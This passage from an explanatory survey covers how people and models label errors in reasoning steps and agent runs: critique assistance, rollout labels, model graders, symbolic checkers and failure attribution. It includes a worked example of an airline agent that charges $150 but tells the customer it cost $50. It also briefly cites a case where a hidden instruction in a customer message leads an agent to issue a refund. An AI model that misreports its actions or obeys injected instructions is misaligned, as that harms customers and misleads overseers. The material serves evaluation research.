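Splitting works best when people can see an error inside one part and the overall judgement doesn't depend on how the parts fit together, as when checking whether each citation in a long document supports its sentence. It works badly for judging irony, consistency between distant sections, and details that become important later. It is also risky when every part has to be right, because small doubts about many parts can add up to an almost certain failure that people don't notice when they check each part separately.

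Developers can test a division before relying on it by giving the same parts to two groups of annotators. One group sees only each part and a short summary, while the other sees the surrounding text. If the two groups' labels often differ, the parts are too small or the summaries leave out too much. During the main work, annotators should be able to request more context, and the software should record when they do.

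Some cases still need a judge who has seen everything. Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 books. The reading and writing took over 1,000 hours in total, but the readers' ratings showed how far the model's final summaries fell short of the human ones. Ratings of the separate tasks would have made the model look better than it was.

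## AI help for annotators and labels made without people

A language model can help an annotator judge a whole output by reading it first and writing critiques, short comments that each point out a possible flaw. The annotator checks these comments and also looks for flaws unaided. This helps when a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. For example, an annotator could easily overlook the false rewriting in the class-average solution, but a comment that one of the two scores of 100 has become 80 takes only seconds to check.

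### Annotators with a list of critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this at OpenAI on short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, deliberately putting a hard-to-notice flaw in some of them. Annotators had to list every flaw they could find. Half worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt with one click and then edit.

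Annotators with AI help found about 50% more flaws than those without it. The deliberate flaws give the clearest test because the people who wrote them knew what annotators should find. Annotators found these flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from annotators with help and 73% from those without, so the help hardly changed the share of invalid critiques, but it did increase their number. Annotators with help averaged 0.96 valid critiques per summary, against 0.62 without, which implies about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary against 0.23.

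Most of the extra critiques concerned minor flaws, but the average rating of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The annotators may have noticed real problems they would otherwise have missed, or a list of complaints may have made them harsher.

A model can also recognise that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues found this gap between recognising and explaining flaws, and it did not clearly narrow in larger models. When a model can't explain the flaw, its critique gives the annotator nothing to check, although a plain warning might still be useful.

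### Real bugs and invented ones

Two years later, OpenAI repeated the idea with stronger models and harder material. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and these ratings were used to train a reward model for the critic. Knowing the bug made rating much easier, because the contractor could check whether each critique mentioned it.

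The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The natural bugs are the fairer test because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted ones, but they were also easier for people, since a person had already caught each of them.

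Critic models also report bugs that don't exist. People working alone reported the fewest of these, critic models working alone reported the most, and people who started from CriticGPT's critique fell in between. The critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted suggested comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false claims.

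A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ · number of comments

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the shorter one ranks higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers did not know which balance would give the best training labels, and it was too expensive to collect new labels and train a new model at each setting to find out.

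In another test, a critic model checked ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison combines two effects, because the critic both chose which answers the reviewer saw and helped the reviewer find the flaws. A project that can afford only a few second reviews could use a critic just to choose the answers, and have reviewers look for flaws without seeing the critique.

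Both experiments used models that are now old, and the code was short. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that spread across many lines, which are more like the errors in a long proof or an agent's run.

### Drafts that people correct

A model can also label every step and leave people to correct its mistakes. This saves the most time if people can skip the labels that are probably right, so a project needs a way to predict which those are.

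Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, used agreement between two models for this. They collected 3,872 reasoning chains about sound recordings, with 23,497 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, which come from different companies, labelled each step separately. The amount of disagreement then decided what people did:

| The two models | What people did |
|---|---|
| agreed on every step | checked a random sample of 200 chains |
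| disagreed slightly | two people labelled every chain, and a third settled disputes |
| disagreed substantially | the same, after first discarding chains with poor reasoning, badly divided steps or unreliable model labels |

Zhao and colleagues chose models from different families because similar models may make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of steps. If their mistakes are independent, only about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If each model shares half its mistakes with the other, the figure is about 5.6%, and nobody reviews most of those steps.

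The sample of 200 chains is meant to catch this. Two reviewers checked each chain and agreed with each other on over 95% of the error positions. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' shared labels are reliable, but a more useful figure would be how often the reviewers' labels matched the models'. If the reviewers could see the models' labels while they worked, part of their agreement would also come from seeing the same labels.

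*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave more of the work to a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning steps needed to answer 1,340 questions about images and videos, and people corrected anything wrong, missing or unnecessary. The researchers checked a tenth of each annotator's work and discarded all of that annotator's labels if more than 30% of the sample failed. They applied the same 30% limit to a final sample. That limit is lenient, given that other models' reasoning has to match these steps.

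The test results suggest that the draft may have influenced the finished reference. On the image questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning covered 70% of the reference steps and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash's covered 63%. None of the other 12 models reached 60%, although two of them gave more right answers than either Gemini model. The Gemini models may have written more complete reasoning, or the annotators may have left most of Gemini's draft unchanged, so that other models lost points for solving the problem differently. Having several models draft the reference would reduce this risk.

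### Measuring how often annotators copy a suggestion

People who see a suggested label may accept it without checking, a tendency known as automation bias. The experiments at OpenAI give only indirect evidence about it. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, annotators edited 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, but they were free to ignore the others. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors deleted many suggestions, so they were at least reading them.

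Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a model's right-or-wrong label is mistaken for 20% of solutions, and annotators without help are right 80% of the time whatever the model would have suggested. With the suggestion in front of them, they are right 95% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

0.8 · 95% + 0.2 · 40% = 84%

This is four points better than without help. But three-quarters of the remaining errors repeat the model's own mistakes, whereas without help only a fifth of the errors fell on the solutions where the model made those mistakes. A reward model could learn such a consistent pattern more easily than scattered slips. McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding new ones that make training worse.

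A project can measure how much false AI suggestions mislead annotators by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of solutions. Experts later decide the right labels for these solutions and for an equal number of assisted ones, without knowing which are which. The two groups should be compared only on solutions where the model's suggestion was wrong, whether or not annotators saw it. If annotators mislabel 60% of these with the suggestion and 20% without it, the suggestion raises their error rate by 40 percentage points. Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal this problem, since they may accept the same false suggestion.

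Such a sample has to be fairly large. With 100 solutions in each group and a model that is wrong 20% of the time, each group contains only 20 useful cases, and the 40-point difference has a margin of error of about ±28 points. With 100 useful cases in each group, the margin falls to about ±12. A cheaper method is to attach wrong suggestions to gold questions. These suggestions should resemble the model's real mistakes, because annotators will easily reject absurd ones. Annotators can also record their own label before the suggestion appears, which gives up some of the time saved but preserves an independent judgement.

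### Labels from rollouts

If a problem has a known answer, a program can produce step labels without annotators. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes how this worked for Math-Shepherd, a widely used training dataset. A program cut each solution off after a step, and a language model continued from there several times. The step's score was the share of these continuations, called rollouts, that reached the right answer.

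Suppose a program cuts the class-average solution off after step 7, the false rewriting, and a model finishes it eight times. Two rollouts continue from the false sum and end with 83.33. The other six check the sum against the question, find the missing points and end with the correct answer, 84. The step therefore scores 6/8, or 0.75. If the program labels a step "right" when at least one rollout succeeds, it labels the false rewriting "right".

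The score is therefore an estimate of how often this model reaches the correct answer from that step. It can be high for a false step that the model later corrects, or for one that doesn't affect the answer, such as the claim in the face-mask solution that there are two days in a day. It can also be low for a correct step. The generator in OpenAI's study solved one trigonometry problem in 0.1% of attempts. If a correct first step left that rate unchanged, all eight rollouts from it would fail 99% of the time, and the program would label the step wrong.

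Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate, since six successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 41% to 93%. More rollouts narrow this range, but they make the "at least one success" rule more lenient. A step from which the model succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing with eight rollouts, 81% with 16 and over 99% with 64. Two datasets that use the same rule with different numbers of rollouts can therefore have different labels for the same step.

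The method needs no annotators, but it takes a lot of computation. Labelling all 14 steps of the class-average solution with eight rollouts each takes 112 rollouts. If only the first error is needed, a binary search can avoid most of this work. It tests a step in the middle, then searches the second half if the rollouts succeed and the first half if they fail. Four tests, or 32 rollouts, are enough to find which of the 14 steps contains the first error, or that none does. The search works only if the chance of success stays low once it has dropped. If a solution goes wrong and later recovers, the search can continue in the wrong half.

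Rollout scores are useful when a program has to choose which of several unfinished solutions to continue, because that choice depends on each solution's chance of reaching the correct answer. They are much less suitable for tutoring, or for checking an argument that somebody will rely on. Gadetsky and colleagues note that researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that predict whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether the final answer will be correct. Anyone who combines two sets of step labels should first check which of these each set records.

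A second check can make rollout labels stricter. Pisano and Navigli mention that Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined rollouts with a language model that judged each step. Such a judge can reject the sentence "there are 2 days in a day" however many rollouts succeed. But the judge can also be wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the solution. Zhao and colleagues found signs that models are biased when they judge their own reasoning, so the judge should preferably come from a different model family.

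### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues did without both annotators and known answers. Their method places a plus or minus sign after each step to mark it right or wrong, and reads off how probable a language model finds each sign. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.95 after the first, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The possible positions of the first error then score as follows:

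| First error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| step 2 | 0.95 · 0.7 | 0.67 |
| step 3 | 0.95 · 0.3 · 0.4 | 0.11 |
| none | 0.95 · 0.3 · 0.6 | 0.17 |

The method favors step 2. It also scores several solutions in one sequence, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The combined score could be high simply because every solution had its error at the same position, so the researchers added a correction. They then trained a PRM to choose the positions with high scores.

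The trained model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error in a solution than the same language model scoring each solution separately. When choosing among eight solutions, it did about as well as several PRMs trained on human labels.

These results show that a language model can contain more information about errors than a single judgement from it reveals. They don't show that the model can learn to recognise errors that seem plausible according to its own judgements, since all the training signal comes from the model itself. The method also benefited indirectly from human work. It trained on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels, but OpenAI had selected most of those solutions with a reward model trained on annotators' labels.

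### Model graders and olympiad proofs

Rollouts can't be used to label a proof because it has no separate final answer to check. A model has to read the proof and judge it, and the natural standard for its judgments is how well experts agree with one another.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs written by language models and graded by people. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

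Even at the higher figure, many of the proofs a model accepts would be flawed. Suppose 30% of 1,000 proofs are correct, and a grader is right on 87.7% of the correct proofs and 87.7% of the flawed ones. It accepts about 349 proofs, and 86 of those, about a quarter, are flawed. It rejects the other 651, including 37 of the 300 correct proofs. A project willing to lose those 37 could have experts read only the accepted proofs. In *Hard2Verify*, grading and review took about two and a half hours per proof. At that rate, the work would take about 890 hours instead of 2,550.

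A strict prompt that asked for step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model started to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model that checks step by step can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

When models accepted flawed proofs, they often either repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and gave the proof credit for it. People who know a subject well can make the second mistake too. One of the better prompts took advantage of this tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

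Combining prompts helped the smaller models. The researchers ran a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 runs accepted it. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. It also made the verdicts more repeatable, though a grader can be consistently wrong.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder task, marking each proof from 0 to 7 instead of passing or failing it. They inserted subtle errors into official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error should lower the mark by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions.

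The experts' agreement was 0.76 on a weighted version of kappa, which counts each disagreement in proportion to the square of the difference in marks. A two-point gap therefore counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%.

No model reached 0.70, even when given an official solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best result was 0.53. Asking a model 16 times and taking the most common mark helped only slightly, presumably because the attempts contained the same misreadings.

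Some of the models also marked too generously. With the official solution and 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were too high by 1.4 points on average and Kimi K2.5's by 2.2, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too strict. Pandit and colleagues had also found that weak verifiers passed nearly every step of an olympiad proof.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the marks by having the model write a defence of each possible mark and then judge which defence was fairest, with more attempts for the promising ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. The method needs an official solution, which a new theorem doesn't have.

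The two studies set different tasks, which may be why they seem to disagree about how close models are to replacing experts. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90.4% agreement among human graders in competitions that only pass or fail a solution, which is not far above the best balanced accuracy in the other study. The gap between models and experts is wider when a grader has to decide how much of a proof is still valid after an error, and labelling steps also requires that kind of judgement. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the sample was only 48 solutions to six problems, and stronger models may have narrowed it since. On this evidence, a model can sort proofs before experts read them, but it shouldn't make the final decision about which ones are correct.

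### Labels from symbolic checkers

Some problems have rules strict enough for a program to judge every step exactly. Pisano and Navigli used planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks or pushing boxes around a grid. The program knows the current state, the allowed actions and the goal. It tries random actions in each state, and a planner that always finds the shortest solution assigns each action a reward:

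| Kind of action | Reward |
|---|---|
| not allowed in this state | 0 |
| makes the goal impossible to reach | 0.25 |
| forces a return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| allowed, but not part of a shortest solution | 0.75 |
| part of a shortest solution | 1 |

Pushing a box into a corner from which it can never move would earn 0.25, because the move is legal but puts the goal out of reach. The planner can prove that the goal is out of reach, whereas rollouts only show whether one model happened to succeed. The categories also distinguish whether a step is allowed from whether it helps, which rollouts do not.

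The program produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems and translated them into ordinary language. Adding these steps to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved reward models, especially outside mathematics. Pisano and Navigli argue that exact labels are needed partly because up to 25% of the labels in PRM800K could be wrong. They base that figure on the 75% pass mark in the annotators' entry test, which gives little idea of the actual error rate.

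Planning steps are still a narrow kind of reasoning. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, came closer to the errors that annotators look for, with the following procedure:

1. A program builds a chain of logical steps, and a prover (software that tests whether a conclusion follows from given facts) confirms each one.
2. The program replaces one conclusion with a false one.
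3. For most types of error, the prover confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps.
4. The program works out all later steps again as if the false conclusion were true.
5. The program turns the correct chain and the faulty one into ordinary language with the same names and background.

This produces a chain with a known first error followed by errors inherited from it, much like the class-average solution. The first four steps of the procedure need no human judgement about where the error is. The last step, translation, is a weak point because clumsy wording can make a valid step in the chain look wrong or hide the error.

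Chi and Wang then tested language models on 100 of these chains, each with seven to ten steps. The best model, Gemini 3.1, classified 94.1% of all steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of chains. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is a different ability from judging steps. But the gap could arise without a separate ability, because a model's mistakes add up along the chain, as an annotator's do. A model that is right on 94.1% of steps and makes independent mistakes would locate an error at the fifth step only 74% of the time, which is lower than Gemini's 82.5%.

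Reward models trained on 20,000 of the chains became better at choosing answers to logic problems. Their average score on *ProcessBench*, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, rose from 4.1 to a still very low 19.2 out of 100. Exact labels evidently don't make up for training a reward model on problems that differ from those it will be used on.

Mathematicians can get the same certainty for real proofs by writing them in a formal language such as Lean, so that people only have to check the definitions and the statement. But most models and mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and Naik and colleagues note that the ambiguities and gaps in such proofs still make them hard to translate automatically.

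A successful check shows that the formal proof is valid, but the original proof may still contain an error that the translation fixed. A failed check gives no label until someone finds out whether the error is in the original proof or in the translation.

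## Judging the actions of agents that use tools

Agents search the web, query databases, edit files and send messages. Few of these actions follow rules strict enough for a symbolic checker, so people still have to judge many of them. Labels designed for written solutions only partly suit these actions.

### A flight change that goes wrong

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her flight from Tuesday to Wednesday, but only if the change costs no more than $100.

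| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up the booking | Tuesday 09:00, Basic fare |
| 2 | requests the fare rules | the server times out |
| 3 | requests them again | a change costs $150 on a Basic fare and $50 on a Standard fare |
| 4 | notes that the booking has a Standard fare | |
| 5 | concludes that the change costs $50, which is within the limit | |
| 6 | searches for Wednesday flights | a free seat at 09:00 |
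| 7 | changes the booking | a receipt for $150 |
| 8 | tells the customer that the change cost $50 | |

In a written solution, a later line can fully correct an earlier mistake. Here, the agent takes the customer's money at step 7. If it noticed the receipt at step 8, it could tell her the true price but might not be able to get the money back.

Some failures start outside the agent. The timeout at step 2 came from the server, and the agent's request was reasonable. Tools can also return false information. If the airline's database had wrongly listed the booking as Standard, step 4 would have been reasonable given that data, but the customer would still have paid $150.

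The task also has more than one good solution. The agent could have searched for Wednesday flights first, or asked the customer to confirm her fare. A reference run, like a reference solution in mathematics, shows only one valid approach.

Real runs are also far longer than this one. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 agent runs on research questions and software repairs. The software logs averaged about 617,000 tokens, and the longest research log had about 7.5 million. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 31 hours to read an average software log. Much of that text is presumably repetition and formatting, but the annotator still has to find the parts that matter.

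### Step labels in AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for every step of 1,000 trajectories. The tasks came from four existing tests, with 50 from each: HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GAIA (harder research questions), BFCL (sequences of tool calls) and τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations). Five models attempted each task. The trajectories had 8,509 steps in total, where a step was one message from the agent, including any tool call in it.

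Each step received one of three labels:

- **+1** if it is correct and clearly advances the task, or if it finds and corrects an earlier error
- **0** if it is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as following a valid link that turns out to be broken
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, for instance because the agent misreads a tool's output, breaks a policy, or repeats a failed action without changing its approach

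The middle label matters more here than in mathematics, because an agent often has to try things to learn how its surroundings behave.

After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to a subtask that the error doesn't affect. In the flight change, steps 1 and 3 get +1, the timeout gets 0, and steps 4, 5, 7 and 8 get −1. Careful annotators could disagree about step 6, because the rule covers steps that are "causally related" to a mistake. The search in that step doesn't use the false fare, but the agent ran it only because that fare made the change seem affordable.

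The labels also don't distinguish step 5 from step 7, although only step 7 harmed the customer. Deshpande and colleagues had annotators rate the impact of each error as low, medium or high, which would separate the two steps.

All the annotators in *AgentProcessBench* had a degree in computer science and at least a year's experience with language models. Pilot studies had shown that steps in complex tool use were hard to judge, so the annotators could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. Two people labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion.

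Fan and colleagues tested whether the suggestions had swayed the annotators by having a separate group label 100 of the trajectories without suggestions. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that the suggestions made the work easier without causing much bias. But shared suggestions can raise agreement among the annotators who see them. The final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators rejected many of them, but how often they accepted a wrong one is unknown.

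In failed runs, 32% to 65% of steps were wrong, depending on the test, compared with 4% to 14% in successful runs. Fan and colleagues conclude that runs fail because mistakes accumulate, not because of a single bad action. Their labels can't establish this, because under the carry-over rule, one early error that the agent never corrected would produce the same pattern.

The share of correct steps is also a poor way to compare agents. The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before taking more wrong steps.

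### How well models judge the steps

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. One score was the share of steps that a model labelled correctly. The other was the share of trajectories in which it found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking mode | 81.6% | 65.8% |
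| Kimi K2.5, thinking mode | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking mode | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Unlike the score in *ProcessBench*, the last column gives credit to a judge that passes every trajectory, so the lower figures may reflect little ability to find errors. Stronger models have come out since, so the top scores are probably out of date.

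The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely gave +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent does with the results several steps later. On the longest quarter of trajectories, the models' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on single steps and by 11 to 22 points on the first error.

The carry-over rule may help a judge that can follow which steps depend on an error. Fan and colleagues had models choose among eight attempts at each GAIA question, based first on the models' verdicts on whole attempts and then on their step labels. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, the chosen attempt was right 64.2% of the time under the carry-over rule and 50.9% when the model judged each step independently. Without thinking mode, it was right 49.1% of the time under the rule and 52.8% without it. These percentages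 are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so the differences would be seven questions with thinking mode and two without.

### Correcting each step before the agent goes on

Annotators can keep a mistake from causing errors in later steps by fixing it as it happens. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, used this method on 485 questions written to need several tool calls and have a checkable answer. A language model first proposed a plan, which the annotator approved or changed. The model then worked through the task one step at a time, and each step had a thought, a choice of tool and the input for that tool.

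The annotator marked each of these three parts correct or incorrect and rewrote whatever was wrong. The model then continued as if it had written the corrected version itself. Each run ended when the annotator agreed that there was enough information to answer the question. The annotation produced 1,731 step labels and a complete, correct run for every question.

In the flight change, an annotator would rewrite step 4 to state that the booking has a Basic fare. The agent would then probably tell the customer that the change costs $150, and stop. Every label in such a run concerns a new mistake, because earlier errors have already been corrected. Each correction also pairs a wrong step with a right one from the same situation. If the annotator sees each tool call before it runs, they can stop the agent from doing lasting harm, although this hardly mattered in *ToolComp*, where the tools mostly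 looked up facts or did calculations.

The drawback is that nobody finds out what the agent would have done next. It might have reread the booking at step 5 and corrected itself, or it might have ignored the receipt at step 8, a separate weakness that doesn't show up in the corrected run. A reward model trained only on such data has no examples of the steps that follow a mistake, as is also the case with labels that stop at the first error.

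When several courses of action are reasonable, annotators may also steer the run towards the one they prefer. Nath and colleagues inspected every example by hand. They also ran four strong models on the finished questions and rechecked any question where all four disagreed with the official answer.

They used the pairs to test models as judges, by asking which of two steps was the human correction. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly 80% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 58%, where guessing would give 50%. These are 2024 models. The test is easier than finding an error in a log, because the judge only has to choose between two steps, one of which is known to be wrong.

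### Finding the cause in a long log

When an agent fails in ordinary use, a developer wants to learn from the finished log what to fix. Three studies had people locate errors in such logs. Deshpande and colleagues had annotators look for every error. *CodeTracer* (2026) worked backwards from failed software tests. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) considered only errors that harmed the final answer. Two of the studies labeled spans, which are either recorded units of activity, such as a model call or a tool call, or passages of the log that belong together.

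| | Runs | What people labelled | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | 148 | every error in 1,987 spans, with its type and impact | four experts, then four rounds of review |
| *CodeTracer* | 3,326 or 4,354 | wrong and useless steps, and the step that began the failure | the researchers themselves |
| *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* | 2,790, of which 1,000 form the test | spans with harmful errors | experts, helped by a language model |

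Deshpande and colleagues' annotators found 841 errors, a median of five per run. About 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and many of these had little effect. A full list like this is useful for improving an agent in general, but it doesn't show which error caused a particular failure.

Annotation took 30 to 40 minutes per run, and the reviews took another 80 minutes. At that rate, the 400 hours in the earlier budget would cover a little over 200 runs. Reviewers changed between 5% and 6% of the spans they checked. Deshpande and colleagues take this as high agreement between annotators, but the reviewers were checking existing labels, so they may have missed some of the same errors. Nobody checked the logs against outside sources, so the annotators would have had no way to tell if a web page had given the agent a false figure.

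In *CodeTracer*, the annotator starts from the failed test, finds the step that caused it, and traces that step back to the earlier decision that led to it. The search ends when the earlier steps contain no error. In the flight change example, the annotator would start from the $150 charge at step 7, go back to the conclusion at step 5, and stop at the false fare at step 4 because steps 1 to 3 are sound. This method skips most of the log, including errors unrelated to the failure.

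The annotators in *CodeTracer* also had the reference solution and could enter the software environment to check doubtful cases. If an installation failed because of a network problem, they marked the step wrong only if the agent could have avoided it. Each annotator labelled all the runs on a given task, so they understood the task well but may have come to expect the same mistake each time. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of runs and agreed on which step began the failure with a kappa of 0.73. The paper gives the number of runs as 3,326 in one place and 4,354 in another.

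The agents in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* search for evidence and write an answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses are normal in this work, so annotators had to separate them from errors that made the answer unreliable. The paper also introduces a checking method that lists the agent's claims and searches the log for evidence for each one. The method improved models' accuracy in locating errors by up to 30 percentage points.

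*CodeTracer* also found that models were better at identifying wrong steps when the log was better organised. Its software arranges the steps in a tree, where actions that change something start a new branch and actions that only look at something stay on the current one. The models' F1 scores rose from 16–19% with the raw log to 46–48% with the tree.

On the runs collected by Deshpande and colleagues, the best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named both the place and the type of an error correctly only 18% of the time on research questions and 5% on software tasks. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested the newer GPT-5.4 in two ways:

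| How GPT-5.4 judged the log | Right place, research | Right place, software |
|---|---|---|
| whole log at once | 29% | 7% |
| mainly span by span | 82% | 86% |

Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which developed the span-by-span method. They conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's ability. The gain is large, but their measure is the share of reported spans that contain an error, so it doesn't penalise a judge for missing errors. About 29% of all spans contain an error, so a judge that picked spans at random would score about 29% on the whole set. GPT-5.4 scored only 7%, which suggests that it had trouble identifying the right span in a huge file, whether or not it recognised the error.

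### Where an error shows and where it began

The mistake in the flight change begins at step 4 but is easy to overlook until the receipt arrives at step 7. A reader who compares each step only with the previous one might accept step 4, since the fare rules mention a Standard fare. Marking step 7 as the error would lead a developer to fix the booking tool, which worked correctly.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to refund the order, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund is the most visible step, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

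*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap in written reasoning. In one example, a model explains why a ten-year-old boy has diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause, and steps 3 and 4 add plausible facts about the immune system. The first obvious error appears at step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A method that checked the steps in order identified step 5 as the source of the error.

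Wang and colleagues have a language model check whether each step follows from the earlier steps and whether the next step can validly build on it. The model then picks up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one, and checks whether the new version fits the steps around it. On the smallest artificial arithmetic problems, this method scored slightly lower than checking the steps in order (98.4% against 99.4%). On the largest, where an error could spread further, it scored higher (56.5% against 46.6%).

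On ordinary text, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the method found the first error in 38% of faulty medical solutions, compared with 29% for checking in order. But it passed only 72% of the flawless solutions, compared with 80% for checking in order.

Rewriting a single step also has a weakness when the later steps stay the same. If someone corrects step 4 of the flight change to "Basic fare", step 5 still gives the price as $50, which no longer follows. Correcting the step where the error began can then look like introducing an inconsistency. An agent can instead run the rest of the task again from the corrected step.

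### A test that settles the origin

*ReCast* (2026) and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) define the origin of a failure by such a rerun. Everything before step t stays fixed, a correct action replaces step t, and the agent continues from there. The origin is the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success:

t* = min { t : the run succeeds when step t is corrected }

In the flight change, correcting step 4, 5 or 7 could save the run, because the agent can still refuse the fee at each of these steps. Step 4 is the earliest of the three. Correcting step 8 can't save the run, because the customer has already paid.

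A single rerun can give the wrong answer, because agents don't behave the same way every time. Suppose this agent misreads the fare in 30% of attempts. If someone rewords step 3 without changing its meaning and runs the rest again, the run will succeed about 70% of the time, and step 3 will look like the origin. A safer test runs the task many times from each step, both with the original action and with the corrected one. The results might look like this:

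| Step | Success with the original step | Success with the corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 5% | 95% |

Only step 4 makes a difference. A handful of reruns is enough to show a gap this wide, but reliably detecting a rise from 70% to 90% takes about 60 reruns of each kind. The correction must also add nothing that a correct step wouldn't contain. Adding a reminder to step 3 that the booking has a Basic fare would prevent the later mistake, even though nothing was wrong with the original step 3.

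Some failures result from more than one step. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day and, in a separate step, enters the wrong passenger's name. Correcting only one mistake would still leave the ticket useless. *FALAT* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest set of steps that must be corrected together for the task to succeed, which here is both. *CausalFlow* (2026), which replaces steps and reruns the task, found a working repair for 42.7% of failed runs, though it accepted some repairs based on a predicted outcome rather than a rerun. The other failures may have had several causes, or the software may not have found the right correction.

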